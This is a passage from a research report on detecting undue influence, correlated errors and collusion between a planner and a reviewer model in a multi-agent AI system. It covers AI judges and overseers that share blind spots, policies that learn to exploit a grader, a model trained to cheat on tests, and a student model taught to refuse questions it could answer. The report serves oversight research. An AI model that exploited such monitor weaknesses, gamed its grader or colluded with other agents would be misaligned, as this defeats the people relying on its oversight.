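Part of a message's effect remains even when the message is about the wrong problem, and the rest comes from content about the right one. With Qwen3 4B on school mathematics, these two parts nearly cancelled. A message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 percentage points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of them, leaving a total drop of 1.00 point. On harder mathematics, the same model gained 15.00 points overall, of which 8.33 remained when the message was about another problem.

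This method is well suited to detecting undue influence, because a planner's message about another payment contains no evidence about the current one. If such a message makes the reviewer more likely to approve, the reviewer is responding to something it should ignore. A drop in approvals is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may only have detected that the message didn't match the payment, just as the wrong content may have confused the model in the school mathematics test.

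Zhang and Emu also separate the information a message contains from the information the receiver uses. They test whether the message reveals that the sender's answer was correct, and separately whether changing the message changes the receiver's predictions. They use the self-generated message to test whether the sender contributes anything the receiver could not have produced alone. If the sender does not, a designer can remove the channel, and any undue influence it carries, with little loss.

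### Tools needed

**Features comparable across models.** The probes in NARCBench are trained separately for each model, and activation alignment is meaningful only because all the agents in a team share the same model. C2C shows that a learned translation can carry useful information between different models, but it translates whole states and was built to improve performance. An analyst would need a translation that preserves individual features, so that "certain about the payee" in the planner corresponds to a known feature in the reviewer. One test would be to set the feature in one model, translate the result into the other, and check that the second model's behaviour changes as predicted. The full experiment does not require such a translation, because F and G can represent different things. But without it, an analyst would have to search for the features again whenever a developer replaced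 one of the models.

**Sender-to-receiver tracing.** Attribution graphs cover the inside of each model, and Meng and colleagues' method covers the path from message to receiver, but neither covers how the planner writes the message. Each word the planner picks is partly random and affects the words that follow, so a small change in a feature can produce a completely different draft. A tracing tool would have to either estimate the feature's effects over many drafts or measure how changing the feature alters the probability of one fixed draft. The second option takes much less computation, but it would miss drafts that the planner writes only after the change.

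**Permission labels on features.** FIDES and CaMeL label data by its source. Labelling a feature is harder because the same feature can have both proper and improper effects. For example, the planner's certainty is permitted to affect the verdict through the documents the planner cites but not through the planner's tone, so each permission has to cover a feature and a route together. People would also have to agree on the labels. The annotators in the study by Liao and colleagues often disagreed even about written statements, and features are usually more ambiguous than sentences.

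**A measure of unexplained influence.** The recovery ratio ρ gives a partial measure, since 1 − ρ is the share of a message's average effect that the chosen activations fail to reproduce. However, errors can cancel out in the average. If two messages each have an effect of 2 and the replacements produce effects of 4 and 0, ρ is 1 although both replacements are wrong. Meng and colleagues provide a stricter check for a single decision by proving that the answer cannot change if the largest error in any score difference is smaller than the receiver's margin between its first and second choices. For example, if the reviewer favours approval by 1.2 and the largest error is 0.5, the activations account for the verdict. A measure for the whole chain would also have to include whatever the named features fail to explain in the planner.

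**Test systems with planted undue influence.** NARCBench produces collusion by instructing models to collude, and the instructions leave their own traces in the activations. A better test system would contain a reviewer trained to respond to one improper feature of the planner, by a known route and with a known strength. Measuring false alarms would require an otherwise identical version without that route. A third version, in which legitimate evidence has an equally strong effect, would test whether the method detects impropriety and not just influence. Training methods such as gradient routing and interchange intervention training could help put the route in a chosen place. This tool should probably be built first, because the other four can't be validated without a known answer to check them against.

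## Dependence created by shared or joint training

Two components can depend on each other without exchanging anything while the system runs. They may have learned the same mistakes from similar data, or one may have trained on text the other wrote or adjusted to the other's verdicts during training. Changing the messages sent at runtime will not remove this dependence, and a log of those messages will rarely show how it arose.

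### Mistakes that models share

Suppose the payment assistant has two reviewers, and each misses 5% of faulty payments. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If their misses are correlated, the joint rate follows a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to study pairs of AI overseers:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

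Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses. With ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. Out of 10,000 faulty payments, about 262 would get past both reviewers, compared with 25 if their misses were uncorrelated. The second reviewer would catch fewer than half of the 500 the first missed.

Models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, and 20 models on 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 13%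 and 33%. Some agreement above these rates is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

Models from the same developer agreed on more errors, but so did accurate models from different developers. On Helm, a shared developer added 2.2 percentage points to the agreement rate. A one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 points when the other model had average accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

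Kim's measure starts from cases where both models are wrong, so it does not give the ρ in the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for nine judges from seven model families. They classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first supported or contradicted the second, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

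effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Item difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy compared with independent judges. But Kohli defined difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may not match what is hard for a model.

The number of effective votes also depends on the panel's purpose. Li (2026) counts 32 judges as about two votes when counting errors, but as 2.3 to 3.8 when the goal is to reproduce the spread of human opinion (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*). In panels of three or more, correlations between pairs do not determine how often all members fail together. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a standard model fitted to the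 pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Operators of such panels should therefore measure the joint failure rate directly.

### Choosing reviewers from different families

Using models from different developers reduces the correlation, but not by much. Among the 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using probes to read verdicts from their activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

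They conclude that family is a poor basis for choosing an overseer, which may be too pessimistic for accurate reviewers. Correlation accounted for about half of the joint errors in their data, but it accounts for 90% of them in the example with 5% miss rates. In that example, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint misses from about 2.0% to 1.5%, provided the new reviewer was as accurate as the old one.

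An operator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking each reviewer separately whether the invoice exceeds the amount due and whether it does not. If both reviewers answer yes to both questions, they must share an error, so the rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared error. After correcting for the models' bias towards yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' own answers. It misses cases where both reviewers give consistent but wrong answers.

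### Influence through training data

A model can also acquire a trait from another model's output when the output appears to have nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues introduced this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
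2. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers.
3. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, and it mentions cats more often than it did before.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Their explanation was that, under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both started with the same weights, even if the outputs are only numbers.

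If a developer trained the reviewer on the planner's old drafts, the reviewer might acquire the planner's trust in a particular supplier, even if a filter had removed every mention of that supplier. The planner would then have influenced the reviewer through the training data, and changing the current draft would not remove that influence. If both components had instead learned the trust from a third model, that model would be a common cause. The follow-up experiments mostly concern favourite animals, so trust in a supplier may not transfer as easily.

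Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile in experiments using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its training system prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt. A test of the reviewer should therefore use both its training prompt and its deployment prompt.

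*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer when all of a small model's weights were trained. It also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, although the effect was usually much weaker. With Pythia models trained on number lists, 97% of students from the same base model as the teacher showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. Among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

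A shared base model is therefore a strong risk factor for transfer through number lists, but not a requirement. It may matter less when a student learns from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, a common way to train smaller models. With this method, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Testing the planner's effect on the reviewer therefore does not show how much the reviewer affects the planner.

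### How training puts goals into a planner

When a planner and an evaluator are parts of one network, a developer can train them end to end, with a single error signal adjusting every part. Let V be the evaluator's score, d the draft and θ the planner's weights. Training changes θ according to

∂V/∂θ = ∂V/∂d × ∂d/∂θ

The first factor describes how the evaluator's score responds to the draft, so every update moves the planner towards drafts that score higher. After many updates, the planner's behaviour contains information about the goal. If the evaluator gave higher scores to fast payments, the planner may keep drafting them after an engineer installs an evaluator that doesn't score speed. The same signal can shape a module that reads records, which may stop representing differences between accounts if those differences never affected the score. The module boundaries in the designer's diagram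 then no longer show where information about the goal is held.

Separate models that exchange text can adapt in a similar way through reinforcement learning, with one model's verdicts serving as the other's reward. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what passes from a grader model to the student model it rewards in 814 training runs. The students answered factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5.

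In one set of runs, the 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused, so training had taught it to refuse questions it could still answer.

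To check that the verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance edited only those twelve of the grader's verdicts. With a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals when all twelve verdicts were favourable and 90% when all were rejections. This is strong causal evidence because little else differed between the runs.

The loss would be easy to overlook. Students of strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students that had received random rejections and abstained equally often, but the two groups refused different questions. Llama also withheld 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, so comparing the student with the judge would not have revealed the source. In the payment assistant, a reviewer that wrongly rejected a few drafts for one type of supplier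 could teach the planner to stop drafting such payments, and the planner would still avoid them after the reviewer was replaced.

### Adapting to a particular grader

A policy can also learn what raises one grader's scores without getting better at the task. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on scores from judges that gave no written reasoning. As training continued, the policies' scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from a separate, stronger judge began to fall. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within a model family, weaker judges tended to be exploited faster.

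A policy's beliefs about its grader can matter too, as the experiments by Højmark and colleagues on OpenAI's o3 showed. In their preliminary tests, synthetic documents about a single authority gave misleading results, because a model told that one authority liked a coding style would assume that others liked it as well. The main experiments therefore gave the grader and a second authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. The measure compares how often the model shows a behaviour f in two versions of the documents:

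Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other opposes it) − logit R(grader opposes f, other wants it)

R is the rate of the behaviour, and logit R is the natural logarithm of R/(1 − R). The gap for the promise-breaking task is 0.7 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one.

To test whether this growth meant that later checkpoints paid more attention to anybody's preferences, the researchers also set users, leadership and a fictional European law against each other. Across 14 coding evaluations and four checkpoints, the average gap grew when the grader was one of the two authorities and changed comparatively little when it was not. Training therefore seems to have increased sensitivity to the grader in particular. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uncertain on the other two.

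Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a known authority. It correctly identified the authority for the copies trained to please the grader and the leadership. The copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations, and the researchers attribute this to weak training. Another version, which had learned to cheat on tests, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

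### Telling the cases apart

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes telling coordination apart from correlation as the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems. No single test can distinguish them, but each kind of dependence should produce a different pattern of results across tests.

| Source of the dependence | When a tester changes the draft | When components change partners | Before and after training |
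|---|---|---|---|
| The draft sways the reviewer | The verdict moves | A reviewer that is easily swayed remains so | May be present from the start |
| Both learned the same mistakes | The reviewer still makes the mistake | Appears in any pair with a similar background | Present before they train together |
| The reviewer trained on the planner's output | The acquired trait remains | The trait stays with the reviewer | Appears after training on that output |
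| The planner adapted to the reviewer | The verdict moves if the draft loses the adapted feature | Strongest with the training partner and similar reviewers | Grows during training |

For payments where the planner and reviewer both misread an invoice, the first test is to give the reviewer a correct draft in place of the planner's. If the reviewer then reads the invoice correctly, the planner's draft was influencing it. If it still misreads the invoice, the replay cannot show whether the mistake comes from training the two share or the reviewer learned it from the planner's data. Even when the draft has a clear effect, a common cause may also be present, since both can affect the same payment.

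### Rotating partners

The next test pairs every planner with every reviewer. *ConventionPlay* (2026), which studies cooperation between unfamiliar agents, calls the resulting grid of scores a cross-play matrix. Suppose planner A and reviewer A trained together, while planner B and reviewer B each trained separately. The scores are the shares of a fixed set of faulty payments that get approved:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
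|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 30% | 12% |
| Planner B | 14% | 10% |

If each component had the same effect with any partner, planner A and reviewer A would approve 12 + 14 − 10 = 16%. They actually approve 30%, so 14 percentage points are specific to the pair.

Joint training can produce pair-specific effects in pricing algorithms. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) found that algorithms that had learned to keep prices high together were overfitted to the rival they had trained with. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), algorithms from 1,024 pairs had an average collusion index of 0.669 with their training partners and 0.134 when matched with algorithms they had not trained with. The drop was just as large when the new partners had learned to charge the same price, so the cooperation depended on how each partner responded to price changes.

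Other effects stay with one component. In *PROVE* (2026), language-model agents trained to avoid collusion accepted an untrained partner's work without checking the log in 8.5% of verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both agents were untrained. Changing the partner made little difference to the trained agents' behaviour.

A pair-specific effect doesn't prove that two components adapted to each other. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) paired models in every combination and found leniency concentrated where a model rated its own output. A fair rotation therefore needs a reviewer with the same base model as reviewer A that has never trained with planner A. The rotation should also use new payments. On training questions, the judges in Yue and Vance's experiments accepted their own students' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was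 only 3 points. New questions would test what a student had generalised rather than what it had memorised.

Consistent results across reviewers are also weak evidence of independence, although *Detecting Influence* interprets them as a sign of it. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Students trained with a majority vote of five judges learned to refuse 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals. Rotating among such judges would have produced consistent results because they tended to reject the same correct answers. The secret reviewer that the framework suggests, which the planner never encounters, has the same weakness unless it makes different errors.

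### Comparing versions from before and after training

If a developer has kept old versions, a tester can also pair each version of the planner with each version of the reviewer. If excess wrongful approvals appear only when both are new, that suggests the two adapted together. If they appear with the new planner and either reviewer, the change is in the planner.

The comparison has to use the same cases throughout. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) paired different versions of a searcher, which finds evidence, with different versions of a generator, which answers from it. The researchers counted only questions where the search had succeeded, so the set of questions could change with the searcher. With the generator held fixed, later searchers appeared to lower its accuracy, but this pattern largely disappeared on a fixed set of questions.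 The later searchers had not made the evidence worse for questions that earlier ones could already solve.

Training also changes general ability, so a difference before and after training does not show that the partner caused the change. A better control is a second planner that trains for just as long with a different reviewer. To test for influence through data, Tang and colleagues trained control students on the output of teachers without the preference. A developer could similarly train a second reviewer on drafts from a planner that lacks the suspected trait. Both controls require training more models, which an operator who rents its models usually cannot do.

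### Agreement over time

Operators who cannot retrain anything can still track how often the planner and reviewer agree. A steady rise might mean that the planner is learning the reviewer's habits, but it might equally mean that the planner is making fewer mistakes, invoices have become simpler or a provider has updated a shared model. Sending the same faulty payments through the system every week helps separate these explanations. If the reviewer approves more of the same faulty drafts, better drafting cannot be the reason. This check would miss a planner that learns to phrase faulty drafts more persuasively, so the operator also needs the planner to draft the test payments afresh.

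*Detecting Influence* proposes a warning when the correlation between components rises by more than 0.1 over four weeks, or when the agreement rate stays above 95%. It marks a correlation as yellow from 0.3 and red above 0.5. These thresholds are unvalidated, and the framework gives no rates of false alarms or missed cases.

Simple calculations suggest that some of these thresholds would work badly. If 98% of drafts are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them and sets off the agreement alarm. If the true correlation stays at 0.3 and the operator measures it on 100 payments at a time, chance would produce a rise of more than 0.1 in roughly one comparison in five. With 1,000 payments, this would happen less than 1% of the time. An operator would do better to base thresholds on the normal variation in its own records from periods without system changes, and then check that the alarm detects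 a planner deliberately trained to exploit the reviewer.
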